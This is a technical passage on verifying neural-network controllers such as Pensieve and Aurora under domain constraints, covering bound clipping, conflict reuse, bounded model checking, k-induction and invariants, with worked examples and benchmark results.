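and calculates a new limit for each feature xᵢ in turn. It sets every other feature to the end of its range that leaves the most room for xᵢ. If mᵢ is the resulting sum of the other terms, then aᵢxᵢ ≤ k − mᵢ. When aᵢ is positive, this gives

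xᵢ ≤ (k − mᵢ)/aᵢ.

When aᵢ is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality and gives a lower limit instead. The verifier keeps the old limit wherever it is tighter. For a single constraint, Zhou and colleagues prove that the result is the smallest box that contains every permitted input.

The earlier relation between the buffer b and the number of chunks remaining r, 4r + b ≤ 192, provides an example.

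Suppose a subproblem covers only states with r ≥ 40, where the player has downloaded at most eight chunks. Then 4r is at least 160, so the rule gives b ≤ 192 − 160 = 32, and the buffer's range shrinks from 0–60 to 0–32 seconds. If the subproblem instead has b ≥ 40, the rule gives r ≤ 38.

The rule can also show that a subproblem is empty. If r ≥ 45 and b ≥ 20, then 4r + b is at least 200, which is more than 192. The verifier can discard this subproblem without evaluating the network.

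On the full box, where r ranges from 0 to 48, the rule changes nothing. The smallest value of 4r is 0, so the rule gives b ≤ 192, and the buffer's capacity already imposes a tighter limit. The rule begins to shrink the buffer's range only when a scenario condition or a split raises the lower bound of r above 33.

Even the smaller box, with r from 40 to 48 and b from 0 to 32, contains impossible states. For example, when r = 48 and b = 32, the player has stored 32 seconds of video without having downloaded any.

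### Using the constraint exactly

Complete clipping, the exact version, applies the constraint to each neuron's range directly. Suppose a neuron receives z = b + 5r − 245. Over the full box, its highest value is 60 + 240 − 245 = 55, so the neuron is unstable. But 192 − 4r − b is never negative in a permitted state, so adding any non-negative multiple β of it cannot make z smaller:

z ≤ b + 5r − 245 + β(192 − 4r − b).

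With β = 1, the right-hand side becomes r − 53, which is at most −5, so the neuron is stably inactive over the full box, even though relaxed clipping could not shrink that box.

The verifier has to find the β that gives the tightest bound. It needs to try only 0 and the values of β that make a feature's coefficient zero, which in this example are β = 1 for b and β = 5/4 for r. It can find the best value by sorting these candidates, without a general linear-programming solver.

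With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time, so the resulting bound may not be the tightest possible, though it is still valid. On one hard query, Zhou and colleagues' version took 0.0028 seconds per round of calculations, while the Gurobi solver took 2.47 seconds for about the same accuracy, even when they stopped it after ten iterations.

### Constraints from the search itself

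Most of the constraints that Clip-and-Verify uses don't describe the system around the network. The verifier derives them while it searches, in two ways.

One way to shrink the input domain is to use a linear bound on the output. For the three-neuron network with a capacity of 80, the verifier already has the bound y ≥ 45 − 9.75t. This proves the property wherever t is below about 4.62, so a violation could occur only when 9.75t ≥ 45. Adding that inequality as a constraint narrows the range of t from 0–5 to about 4.62–5, which removes 92% of the box. The verifier still has to split h₁ or find a better bound for the remaining 8%.

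The other source is a split on a neuron. Zhou and colleagues illustrate it with a network whose two hidden neurons receive

z₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 and z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7.

The property to verify is that the output, ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), is never negative. With x₁ between −1 and 2 and x₂ between −2 and 1, both neurons are unstable. The branch where the first neuron is off adds the input constraint x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 ≤ 0. Relaxed clipping then gives x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ 5/7, so z₂ is at most about −2.7 and the second neuron is also off. Complete clipping lowers this bound to −3. Both neurons output zero, which proves the property in this branch.

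Relaxed clipping alone gives a lower bound of −2 and leaves the branch unresolved, but only because the calculation uses z₁ as the lower line for ReLU(z₁). With the equally valid lower line 0, relaxed clipping would have resolved the branch. The other branch contains a real violation at (2, 1), where the output is 1 − 2 = −1.

Unlike such constraints, which hold only in the part of the search that produced them, a domain constraint holds in every subproblem, so the verifier can apply it before the first split and again after each later one. Clip-and-Verify accepts linear constraints from any source, so 4r + b ≤ 192 could be added to its list.

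### What clipping achieved on benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on three sets of queries from the verification competition. The lsnc queries concern controllers that must keep a physical system stable, acasxu concerns aircraft collision avoidance, and nn4sys concerns networks used in computer systems. The table gives the total time for the queries that each version verified, followed by the number of subproblems.

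| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | With complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 115 s, 142.3 million | 99 s, 92.4 million | 84 s, 5.3 million |
| acasxu | 281 s, 7.2 million | 151 s, 3.1 million | 169 s, 1.5 million |
| nn4sys | 1,581 s, 4.4 million | 1,194 s, 2.7 million | 2,846 s, 2.1 million |

The number of subproblems fell most on lsnc, by 96%, but the time fell by only 27%. Each remaining subproblem took about 20 times as long because the verifier did more computation on its bounds. On nn4sys, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems but took 80% longer than no clipping. Relaxed clipping takes little computation and saved time on all three benchmarks.

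Clipping helped hard queries most. One acasxu query timed out without clipping but took 9.2 seconds with relaxed clipping and 6.9 seconds with complete clipping. The easier acasxu queries took about one second each with or without clipping.

Zhou and colleagues also verified the stability of a controller for a simulated drone. Without clipping, the verifier had not finished after three days. It finished in 58 hours with relaxed clipping and in 22 hours with complete clipping. On a version of the task that covered a larger region, it finished only with complete clipping, in 29 hours. The drone queries somewhat resemble queries with a relation between inputs, because the states to check fill only a thin layer of a large box. In the smaller task, this layer contains the states where a measure of stability lies between 0.2 and 0.20001.

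These experiments show that a verifier can use linear constraints with little extra computation and that better bounds can greatly reduce branching. None of them measures the effect of adding a domain constraint. How much 4r + b ≤ 192 would shorten the search depends on how many of the network's neurons it makes stable.

### Reusing work after adding a constraint

An engineer may run a query without a doubtful constraint, find that it takes too long, and then add the constraint and start again. The second run can reuse results from the first. Elsaleh and colleagues store *conflicts*, which are combinations of on/off neuron states that cannot lead to a violation. If a later subproblem contains one of these combinations, the verifier can skip it. If a subproblem contains all but one of the states in a combination, the verifier can set the remaining neuron to the opposite state.

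Conflicts stay valid when the new query is a *refinement* of the old one. Both queries must concern the same network, every input the new query allows must have been allowed by the old one, and every output it counts as a violation must have counted as one before. If the new query had a violating input with a forbidden combination of on/off choices, that input would also be a solution to the old query, but the old search already showed that no solution has that combination.

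In the three-neuron network with b between 0 and 100, the verifier can find that no violation occurs when h₁ is off, because y is then at least 5, and store this result as a conflict. If the engineer then adds the constraint b ≤ 60, the new bounds show that h₁ is always off. The stored conflict already rules out a violation in that case, so the verifier can prove the property without any further calculation for h₂ or h₃.

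Reuse in the opposite direction can make the verifier miss a violation. With b ≤ 60, the verifier can record h₁ being on as a conflict. If an operator later raises the capacity to 100, that conflict is no longer valid. A verifier that kept it would discard every state with more than 70 seconds buffered, including the violation at b = 100 and t = 5, which can now occur. The conflicts also become invalid if a developer retrains the network.

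Elsaleh and colleagues added the technique to Marabou and measured how much time it saved:

- **Splitting difficult queries.** They used 491 queries about a controller for spacecraft docking. When a query timed out, Marabou divided its input region and passed the conflicts on to both halves. The average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a speedup of 1.92.
- **Finding how much an image can change.** Marabou repeatedly tested different limits on the change and reused conflicts only from queries with larger limits. The average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speedup of 1.35.
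- **Explaining a classification.** Marabou searched for a small set of pixels that was enough to determine how a network classified a traffic sign. The final sets were hardly smaller than without reuse, at 844 pixels instead of 849 on average. Only 70 of the 1,000 images produced any conflicts to reuse.

Adding a domain constraint relates the new query to the original in the same way as dividing an input region, so the proof applies unchanged. The saving may differ. Conflicts help only if the first run produced some and they involve neurons that remain unstable under the constraint.

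### When a constraint does not help

A true constraint does not always shorten the search. In the three-neuron example, reducing the capacity from 100 to 80 did not make any of the neurons stable.

A verifier that uses only an input box benefits from a relation between inputs only if the relation shrinks the box. The throughput s and download time d from the earlier example both lie between 1 and 4 and have a product of 4. Every throughput in that range occurs with some download time in that range, so the smallest box that contains all the pairs with a product of 4 is the original one. Suppose a neuron receives s + d − 6. Over the box, this sum ranges from −4 to 2, so the neuron is unstable. The McCormick bound s + d ≤ 5 reduces the upper end to −1, which makes the neuron stably inactive. A verifier that ignores the relation has to branch on this neuron and may return a spurious counterexample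 with s = d = 4.

Exact encodings of discrete values can increase branching. Six indicators for the last bitrate create up to six cases, each with its own search. If U neurons are unstable over the whole range from 300 to 4300 kbps and k of them become stable in every case, the worst-case number of patterns changes from 2ᵁ to 6 · 2ᵁ⁻ᵏ. This is an improvement only if k is at least 3. An engineer can therefore try the plain range first, as with the number of chunks remaining, and add the indicators only if that query returns a counterexample with an impossible bitrate.

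A constraint can make a query take longer if it removes a spurious counterexample that was easy to find. With b up to 100, a verifier that tries the corners of the box immediately finds the violation at b = 100 and t = 5. With b up to 80, no violation exists, and a verifier that bounds each neuron separately has to split the query to prove that. Comparing running times with and without a constraint therefore makes sense only if we also compare the answers.

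## Constraints across a sequence of decisions

Each bitrate that Pensieve picks affects its next input, but a query about a single decision leaves out this connection. Such a query can return a bad state that the player could never reach, and it cannot express a requirement such as "Pensieve eventually leaves the lowest bitrate". A query about several decisions needs constraints that link each input to the previous one.

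### The transition relation

A *transition relation* T(x, x′) is the rule saying which states x′ can follow a state x, given the agent's action in x. Eliyahu and colleagues built a tool called whiRL in 2021 that adds such a relation to verification queries. For Pensieve, the relation has four parts:

- The histories in x′ are those in x shifted by one place, with a new measurement added.
- The number of chunks remaining falls by one.
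- The last bitrate in x′ is the one the agent chose in x.
- The newest measurements in x′ match the size of a chunk at that bitrate.

The relation is a domain constraint between two states because the player makes it true whichever bitrate the network picks. The last bitrate is always the one the agent has just chosen, but whether it is above 300 kbps depends on the network. To separate the constraint from the network's choice, an engineer can write the relation as T(x, a, x′), where a stands for any action, and add a = N(x) as its own condition.

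A state usually has many possible successors, since the agent's action does not determine how the network connection behaves next.

### Bounded model checking

*Bounded model checking* searches for a violation among the first k states of a run, with k fixed in advance. If I describes the initial states and B the bad ones, the query is

I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ (B(x₁) ∨ … ∨ B(xₖ)).

The verifier receives k copies of the network, one for each state. The transition relation ties each copy's input to the input and output of the previous copy.

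Eliyahu and colleagues place the toy network from earlier in a system where both inputs stay between −1 and 1. After a positive output, both inputs rise by at most 0.5 or stay the same. After any other output, they fall by at most 0.5 or stay the same. If the system starts at (0, −1) and the property is that the output is always positive, the answer for k = 1 is UNSAT, because the output at (0, −1) is 2. For k = 2 the answer is SAT, because the inputs can rise to (0.5, −0.5), where the output is 0.

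The single-decision query returned (1, 1) as its counterexample, with an output of −18. The inputs can rise to (1, 1) only from a state where both are at least 0.5 and the output is positive. The output in that region is at most −9, so the system can be at (1, 1) only if it starts there. For any other starting point, (1, 1) is a spurious counterexample under the transition relation, although the property still fails elsewhere.

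Some requirements are met only if the system eventually reaches a good state. To refute one, whiRL searches for a sequence of states that contains no good state and whose last state repeats an earlier one, since the system could then loop forever. In Pensieve, no state can repeat, because the number of chunks remaining falls with every decision. whiRL instead checks whether the agent can fail to reach a good state within a fixed number of steps.

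### Sliding histories

Joining k copies of a network also multiplies the number of inputs by k. Aurora reads 3 features with 10 past values each, so eight successive states have 8 × 30 = 240 entries. But each state after the first repeats nine of the ten values for each feature from the state before and adds one new value. The first state has 30 distinct entries and each of the other seven adds 3, so only 51 of the 240 entries are distinct. For k states, the number of distinct entries is 27 + 3k.

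Without these links, a verifier could give the same past measurement one value in the first state and another in the second. The links are simple equalities, so any solver that accepts linear relations can use them.

Loops reduce the number further. In a loop of length 2, every history alternates between two measurements, so six numbers describe all the entries. But the number of hidden neurons stays at 384, eight copies of Aurora's 48, because each copy applies its weights to a different stretch of the history.

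Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, applied the same idea to a robot with seven distance sensors placed 30° apart. They set each turn to exactly 30°, so a right turn shifts six of the seven readings over by one sensor and only one reading is new. A full circle takes 12 turns, and its 84 readings contain only 12 distinct distances. The relation assumes that nothing around the robot moves while it turns.

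They report, as a general observation, that such constraints reduce the search space and speed up solving. Long sequences still took a long time to verify. Two-step queries about a robot alternating between left and right turns usually took minutes. Twelve-step queries about a robot turning in a full circle usually took hours, and about 29% of them reached the 12-hour limit. All 780 agents tested had reached their target in at least 96% of attempts during training, but 619 of them could get stuck alternating between left and right turns.

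### Permissive relations and spurious runs

When an exact transition relation is too complicated to write down, Eliyahu and colleagues use a permissive one, which allows every transition that can occur and possibly some that cannot. As with a missing constraint on a single input, an UNSAT answer remains valid, but a counterexample may contain an impossible step.

The relation they list for Pensieve has no rule for the buffer level. Suppose the player has 4 seconds of video and downloads the next 4-second chunk in 1 second. The buffer should then hold 7 seconds, but the relation also allows 4 or 60. Since Pensieve's choice depends on the buffer level, a run with a wrong level may include a decision that the agent would never make in practice.

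A simplified buffer rule is

b′ = min(B, max(b − d, 0) + 4),

where b is the buffer before the download, d is the download time and B is the buffer's capacity. The player uses up d seconds of video, or all of it if there is less, and then adds a 4-second chunk. The rule leaves out the time that a real player waits when its buffer is full. It needs only two ReLU functions:

b′ = B − ReLU(B − 4 − ReLU(b − d)).

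A verifier for ReLU networks can therefore include the rule by adding two neurons per step. Or an engineer can leave the rule out, recalculate the buffer levels in any counterexample and discard it if they don't match.

The relation for Aurora shifts the histories but contains no model of the link, so the new measurements can take any values that the rest of the query allows. The table shows what whiRL found for Aurora. "Excellent conditions" means almost no delay and no losses, and "heavy losses" means that at most half of the packets arrive, with little delay.

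| Requirement | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| In excellent conditions, Aurora eventually changes its rate | No violation for k up to 10 | Seconds |
| In excellent conditions, Aurora eventually raises its rate | Violation at k = 2 | Seconds |
| After heavy losses, Aurora lowers its rate at the next decision | Violation at k = 1 | Seconds |
| If heavy losses persist, Aurora eventually lowers its rate | No violation for k up to 8 | Seconds for k up to 3, minutes for 4 to 6, hours for 7 and 8, no answer after 24 hours for 9 and 10 |

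In the violation at k = 2, Aurora keeps lowering its rate in excellent conditions until it reaches the minimum and stays there. A real link could produce this run, because sending less does not cause losses or delay.

For Pensieve, Eliyahu and colleagues checked k from 2 to 8, starting after the first chunk. They found that Pensieve violated the first requirement, that it should not stream a whole video at the lowest bitrate when downloads are fast, for every k, in videos lasting 4(k + 1) seconds, or 12 to 36 seconds. They found no violation of the second requirement, that it should not keep choosing higher bitrates when the buffer holds only one chunk and downloads are slow. The queries took from a few seconds for k = 2 to about an hour for k = 8.

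The missing buffer rule cannot invalidate the second result, but the runs that support the first might not be able to occur exactly as found. The second result also covers at most 36 seconds of video, while the usual test video lasts 193 seconds.

### Two kinds of invariant

To cover runs of any length, an engineer needs an *inductive invariant*, a condition φ that holds at the start and that every transition preserves:

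- I(x) implies φ(x).
- φ(x) and T(x, x′) together imply φ(x′).

"The buffer holds at most B seconds" is an inductive invariant under the simplified rule. The new level is the smaller of B and another number, so it cannot exceed B. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so the condition holds under any policy.

Two other conditions hold under any policy. After the first chunk has arrived, the buffer holds at least 4 seconds at every decision, because the player has just added a chunk. The earlier relation b + 4r ≤ 192, where r is the number of chunks remaining, is also an invariant. It holds at the start, when b = 0 and r = 48, and each download raises b by at most 4 and lowers r by 1, so b + 4r cannot grow. An engineer can add all three conditions to D.

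By contrast, whether "the buffer never empties" is true depends on which chunks the agent picks. It means that every download finishes before the player has used up the stored video, so d < b. Suppose the connection delivers 1 Mbit/s and the buffer holds 4 seconds of video. A 750 kbps chunk contains 3 Mbit and arrives in 3 seconds, leaving 1 second to spare. A 1200 kbps chunk contains 4.8 Mbit and takes 4.8 seconds to arrive, so the video stalls for 0.8 seconds.

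Adding "the buffer never empties" to the domain constraints D could make a proof vacuous. In whiRL's second requirement for Pensieve, the buffer holds 4 seconds of video and every download takes longer than 4 seconds, so each download empties the buffer. With the added constraint, a query over two or more such states would be UNSAT for every network.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) shows how to prove a condition that depends on the agent without joining copies of the network. The method starts with a set of permitted actions for each state and a proof that any agent keeping to them is safe for an unlimited time. The proof supplies an inductive invariant. The verifier then only has to check whether the network can choose a forbidden action in a state that satisfies the invariant. If the result is UNSAT, the safety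 proof applies to the network.

Their running example is a car that follows another at a safe distance. The car may always brake, but it may coast or accelerate only when the distance and relative speed meet certain conditions. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies the same criterion to another car controller.

The method also fits the buffer example, under the operating assumption that throughput is always at least 1 Mbit/s. A chunk of c Mbit then takes at most c seconds to download, so only chunks with c < b are permitted. The lowest bitrate is always permitted, because its chunks are about 1.2 Mbit and the buffer holds at least 4 seconds. The query is whether Pensieve can choose a chunk with c ≥ b when b is between 4 and 60. UNSAT would prove that the buffer never empties after the first chunk, for a video of any length.

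Even a sensible agent might fail this test by choosing a large chunk after several fast downloads, because the query also covers a sudden drop to 1 Mbit/s.

### Assumptions that the agent can break

A property of the form "if A, then G", where A is an operating assumption and G is a guarantee, has a loophole when the agent makes several decisions. The agent can satisfy the property by making A false.

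Synthesis tools construct a controller from a specification. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) give an example in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*. A robot and a moving obstacle share a maze of six cells, and only the middle column connects the upper and lower rows. The robot has to keep returning to the upper left and lower right corners. An obstacle that stayed in the middle column would make this impossible, so the engineer assumes that the obstacle keeps returning to the other two corners.

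An existing tool found a strategy that formally met this specification. The robot waits until the obstacle has moved to the upper row, then drives to the lower left corner and stays there forever. The obstacle can no longer reach that corner, so the assumption is false and the robot no longer has to visit its own corners. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) described the same problem five years earlier.

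A trained network can accidentally satisfy a specification by violating one of its assumptions. For example, the statement "if every download takes less than 4 seconds, the buffer never empties" is true for any agent, because the buffer holds at least 4 seconds of video at every decision after the first chunk. On a 3 Mbit/s connection, an agent that always picks the highest bitrate needs about 5.7 seconds to download each chunk, so playback soon stalls. The agent still passes verification because its downloads take longer than the statement assumes.

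Aurora can do the same with the 5% loss limit. If a link carries 100 packets per second and Aurora sends 120, about 17% of them are lost. A query that includes the limit excludes this run, even though Aurora caused the losses.

In both cases, the engineer can restate the assumption so that it is about something the agent does not control. For Pensieve, the engineer can replace the limit on download times with the assumption that the connection delivers at least 3 Mbit/s, and the transition relation can calculate each download time from the chosen chunk. The agent that always picks the highest bitrate then fails. For Aurora, the assumption can be about the link's capacity, and the losses then follow from the rate Aurora chooses.

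Majumdar and colleagues offer another remedy for synthesis, which is to require that the environment still has some way to meet its assumption after any finite sequence of moves. The robot in the corner fails this test because the obstacle cannot get there. Because the requirement depends on which moves are still available, one cannot check it from a single run or express it by rewording "if A, then G".

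### k-induction

Bounded model checking found no violation of "if heavy losses persist, Aurora eventually lowers its rate" for k up to 8, but left open whether a longer run might contain one. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) answered this question in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* with whiRL 2.0, which adds *k-induction*.

k-induction proves in two steps that a system never reaches a bad state. The first step uses bounded model checking to show that none of the first k states is bad. The second shows that k acceptable states in a row, starting anywhere, cannot be followed by a bad one. With k = 1, this is the test for an inductive invariant. A larger k can succeed where k = 1 fails, because a longer history rules out more of the states that might come before a bad one.

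For a requirement that something good eventually happens, the query is

T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ),

where G describes the good states. It has no condition on where the sequence starts. UNSAT means that no run, however long, contains k states in a row without a good one. SAT is inconclusive, since the sequence may be unreachable or may soon lead to a good state. whiRL 2.0 alternates between this query and bounded model checking, and raises k until one of them settles the matter or time runs out.

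For Aurora under heavy losses, the query was UNSAT at k = 5, after about 4.5 hours. Aurora therefore lowers its rate at least once in every five decisions while such losses last. This result also makes the unfinished searches for k = 9 and 10 unnecessary, because repeating a loop without a good state would produce five consecutive states that are not good, which the k = 5 result rules out.

Amir and colleagues also report proving within seconds, at k = 2, that Aurora eventually raises its rate in excellent conditions. This conflicts with the violation that whiRL found in 2021. Their talk slides list "eventual change" and "eventual increase" as separate properties, so the proof may show only that Aurora eventually changes its rate.

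For Pensieve, they proved a version of the slow-download requirement at k = 1 in about 20 minutes. The proof allows any number of remaining chunks, which removes the earlier limit of 36 seconds. But it fixes the buffer at 4 seconds and gives all eight past downloads the same duration, from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1, so it doesn't cover histories in which download times vary. The formula in their appendix also requires only that Pensieve not prefer the highest bitrate, so an agent that chose the second highest would pass.

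Researchers have since extended k-induction to *barrier certificates*, which are functions of the state that separate the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones. The value of a standard certificate must not increase at any step. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (Wooding, Zhang and Johnson, 2026) allows up to k − 1 temporary increases, each below a threshold. The method uses a neural network as the certificate and builds a model of the partly unknown system from a single recorded run.

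### Searching for bounds

When a property fails, an engineer may want to know under which narrower conditions it holds. whiRL 2.0 can search for such conditions automatically. The search works because a query that is UNSAT for one range is also UNSAT for every range inside it.

In one example, Amir and colleagues asked how heavy Aurora's losses must be before it always lowers its rate. The user sets an upper limit P on the sending ratio, which rises with losses. The tool then uses binary search to find a lower limit. Suppose P is 9:

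1. For ratios from 1 to 9, the query is SAT, because Aurora can fail to lower its rate.
2. The midpoint is 5. For ratios from 5 to 9, the query is UNSAT.
3. The next midpoint is 3. For ratios from 3 to 9, the query is SAT.
4. The next midpoint is 4. For ratios from 4 to 9, the query is SAT again.

The search stops and returns 5 when the two limits are at most 1 apart. Aurora always lowers its rate if all ten past ratios lie between 5 and 9. If every query had been SAT, the published procedure would have returned P without testing it, so the engineer should check that case separately.

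Amir and colleagues ran the real searches, which took a few seconds, on several versions of Aurora. The versions had all been trained on the same data to a similar reward, but they reacted differently to heavy losses. Some failed to lower their rate only when the highest past ratio was at least twice the lowest, as in the invented example. Others failed when the ratios exceeded a certain size.

The resulting bounds are called invariants, but they describe a single decision. The transition relation does not keep the next sending ratio between 5 and 9, so this range is not an inductive invariant. It was proven for one network and may no longer hold after retraining.

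The same search can adjust limits on the output. For excellent network conditions, whiRL 2.0 searched for the largest amount by which Aurora might wrongly lower its sending rate, to within a chosen precision.

### Agents with memory and longer runs

Pensieve and Aurora get information about the past only from the histories in their inputs. A *recurrent network* also has a memory, called the hidden state, which it updates at each step and reads at the next. For such a network, the transition relation must also connect successive hidden states.

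*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) verifies neural agents with memory against formulas in linear temporal logic, which has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". The paper proves that the problem is decidable when the formula covers a fixed number of steps and undecidable in general. For the general case, it combines bounded model checking, a search for loops and a search for inductive invariants.

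One way to find an invariant is to start with the initial states and repeatedly add every state that can follow. If a step adds nothing new, the collected set is an inductive invariant, and the last step is to check that all its states satisfy the property. Another way is to start with all possible states and apply the transition relation repeatedly until every remaining state satisfies the property. The early steps of a run then need a separate check.

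With these methods, Hosseini and colleagues proved that an agent with two recurrent layers of 16 neurons keeps a pole balanced on a cart forever. They proved this for four different limits on the pole's angle, each in less than 12 seconds. For an agent with one layer of 32 neurons, two of the four queries timed out after 10,000 seconds. The proofs apply to a piecewise-linear approximation of the equations of motion, because the real equations contain trigonometric functions.

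They also give a small example of why bounds calculated step by step become too loose. A recurrent network receives two inputs between 0 and 1 and computes

- y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- z′ = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + z),

where z is the memory and starts at 0. Interval bounds give an upper limit of 1 for the memory after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three. In fact the memory is always 0, because y₁ is never larger than y₂. The interval calculation misses this because it treats y₁ and y₂ as independent, and each step adds to the error.

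An exact mixed-integer encoding avoids the error but takes longer. Hosseini and colleagues first use interval bounds to find stable neurons, then solve the remaining problem exactly. For a query about a simulated lunar lander's angle after ten steps, this took 396 seconds, compared with 1,392 for the exact encoding alone. An older method that unrolled the recurrent network into an ordinary one took 8,649 seconds for five steps and timed out at six.

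The growth of such errors still limits many tools that track a network and its environment together. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on drug delivery, cites it as the reason these tools cannot provide guarantees over unlimited time. *Closing the Loop* (2026) accordingly defines its systems with a fixed number of time steps and a set of unsafe states for each step.

A verifier that gives each memory neuron its own range will include hidden states that no history could produce. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that these states lead to spurious counterexamples. They also prove that calculating the exact share of hidden states that cause a violation is #P-hard, which makes an efficient exact method very unlikely.

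Their method collects hidden states from runs of the trained agent and trains a classifier to recognise states that could occur. It then samples hidden states, keeps those the classifier accepts, and estimates how often they lead to a violation. The user chooses the error margin and confidence level. Because the result is an estimate, a result of zero would not prove that no violations exist.

The set of possible hidden states depends on the agent's weights as well as on the environment, so an engineer could not reuse it as a domain constraint for another network. After retraining the agent, the engineer would need new runs and a new classifier.

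## Measured results when the input domain is narrowed

To measure how much a domain constraint speeds up verification, we need two runs that differ only in that constraint. Researchers have often compared smaller and larger input domains, but their smaller domains usually leave out inputs that can occur. A run on such a domain may finish sooner because it doesn't have to verify the network's behavior on those inputs.

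### The 2021 study of Pensieve

Dethise and colleagues did not test their claim that domain constraints speed up verification. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which they let some features of a Pensieve input take any value in their valid ranges and checked whether the top-scoring bitrate could change.

They did this for an invented input with constant throughput and an average buffer level, and for a real input where Pensieve gives several bitrates a high probability.

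| Features free to vary | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| All 8 download times | No answer after an hour | Can change (12.34 s) |
| Latest 4 download times | Cannot change (7.35 s) | Can change (8.62 s) |
| All 8 throughputs | Can change (7.74 s) | Can change (7.91 s) |
| 1 throughput | Cannot change (7.37 s) | Can change (7.71 s) |
| Next chunk sizes | Cannot change (7.26 s) | Cannot change (7.63 s) |
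| Last bitrate | Can change (7.46 s) | Can change (7.87 s) |

In the first two results for the first input, one run was at least 490 times faster than the other, but it answered a narrower question. Both runs used the same valid ranges, which are the domain constraints here. The faster run also fixed the four older download times at their values in the chosen input. Nothing in the player forces them to have those values, so the proof doesn't cover states where the older downloads took longer. The question about all eight download times remains open.

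Most of the other runs took between seven and eight seconds, regardless of how many features were free. Much of that time may be a constant overhead from setting up the query. For the second input, fixing four download times reduced the run time by 30%, and fixing seven throughputs reduced it by less than 3%. The answer stayed the same in both cases.

Dethise and colleagues fixed only the four latest throughputs, leaving the other 21 features unbounded, when they proved that 1200 kbps never scores highest. They give no running time for this proof, so we can't tell how much time they would have saved by bounding those features.

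In another experiment, Dethise and colleagues fixed all features except the buffer and the throughput and mapped Pensieve's decisions. With 6 seconds of video buffered and a throughput below 1250 kbps, Pensieve chose 300 kbps whether the previous bitrate was 300 or 750 kbps. At somewhat higher values, it kept the previous bitrate, which avoids frequent changes in quality. The maps apply only when the other features have the average values used in the experiment.

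### Results that depend on the chosen bounds

The choice of bounds also affects the attacker's power ε, which Dethise and colleagues measured as a fraction of each feature's range. Using the same two inputs, they searched to a precision of 0.001 for the smallest ε that could change Pensieve's decision. The times cover the whole search, which calls the solver repeatedly.

| Features the attacker controls | First input: ε | Time (s) | Second input: ε | Time (s) |
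|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 | 0.081 | 21 | 0.042 | 16 |
| Last bitrate | 0.331 | 47 | 0.056 | 22 |
| Throughputs and download times | 0.200 | 551 | 0.062 | 32 |
| Buffer, chunk sizes, chunks remaining | 0.329 | 93 | 0.135 | 52 |
| Buffer | 0.335 | 114 | 0.140 | 73 |
| Throughputs | 0.288 | 135 | 0.085 | 73 |
| Latest throughput and download time | 0.342 | 163 | 0.104 | 85 |

The second input is easier to attack in every row, as expected for a state in which Pensieve's output doesn't clearly favor one choice. Search time doesn't always rise with the number of free features. For the first input, the search took 21 seconds when the attacker controlled all 25 features, but 114 seconds when the attacker controlled only the buffer. One likely reason is that the 25-feature search stopped at a much smaller ε.

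If the attacker controls only the buffer, we can convert ε from one range to another by arithmetic. If the attacker controls several features, changing one feature's range can require a new search for the smallest ε sufficient for an attack. For example, if the buffer's range is 60 seconds, an ε of 0.081 lets the attacker change the buffer by 4.9 seconds. If the range were 120 seconds, the same ε would allow 9.7 seconds, while the limits on the other 24 features would stay the same. The smallest sufficient ε might then be lower, although the network would be no easier to attack.

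The results for the last bitrate don't fit a single range. For the first input, the attacker had to change this bitrate from 1850 to 300 kbps. An ε of 0.331 then implies a range of about 4,700 kbps, but the six bitrates span only 4,000 kbps. For the second input, a change from 1850 to 1200 kbps with an ε of 0.056 implies a range of about 11,600 kbps. A study that reports such results should therefore list the bounds it used.

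### Pensieve at 60, 80 and 100% coverage

Zangooei and colleagues varied the size of the input domain directly. Their tool, diffRL, joins two copies of the network. The first copy receives a state x and the second receives x + s, where s is a small change. They checked three properties of Pensieve:

- When the measured throughput rises, Pensieve should not choose a much lower bitrate.
- When the buffer is fuller, Pensieve should not choose a much lower bitrate.
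- When any of the features change slightly, Pensieve should not choose a very different bitrate.

In these experiments, a feature could change by at most 0.01, and a difference of at least three bitrate levels, out of six, counted as a violation. diffRL runs a separate query for each pair of bitrates that would violate the property, which gives 6 queries for each of the first two properties and 12 for the third. Gurobi and α,β-CROWN each had 600 seconds per query.

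Zangooei and colleagues ran the queries at three levels of *coverage*, the share of each feature's range that a query includes. At 60% coverage, a feature with a range from a to b is limited to values between

a + 0.2(b − a) and b − 0.2(b − a),

so the query leaves out a fifth of the range at each end. The solvers answered most queries at 60 and 80% coverage. At 100%, many more queries ended as "unknown", especially for the third property.

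These runs support the general claim that a smaller input domain is easier to verify, but the reductions are much larger than the percentages suggest. If all 25 features are limited to 60% of their ranges, the remaining share of the volume is

0.6²⁵ ≈ 0.0000028,

or about 3 millionths. At 80% coverage, it is about 0.4%. By comparison, the constraint b + 4r ≤ 192 on the buffer b and the number of chunks remaining r removes about 16% of the box. A test that removes more than 99% of the volume tells us little about the effect of removing 16%. Volume is also only a rough guide to difficulty, since Dethise and colleagues completed a proof with 21 unbounded features.

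The reduced ranges also exclude states that occur in practice. If the buffer's full range is 0 to 60 seconds, 60% coverage leaves 12 to 48 seconds, which omits the nearly empty buffers where the second property matters most. For the last bitrate, a range of 300 to 4300 kbps shrinks to 1100 to 3500 kbps, which excludes three of the six possible values.

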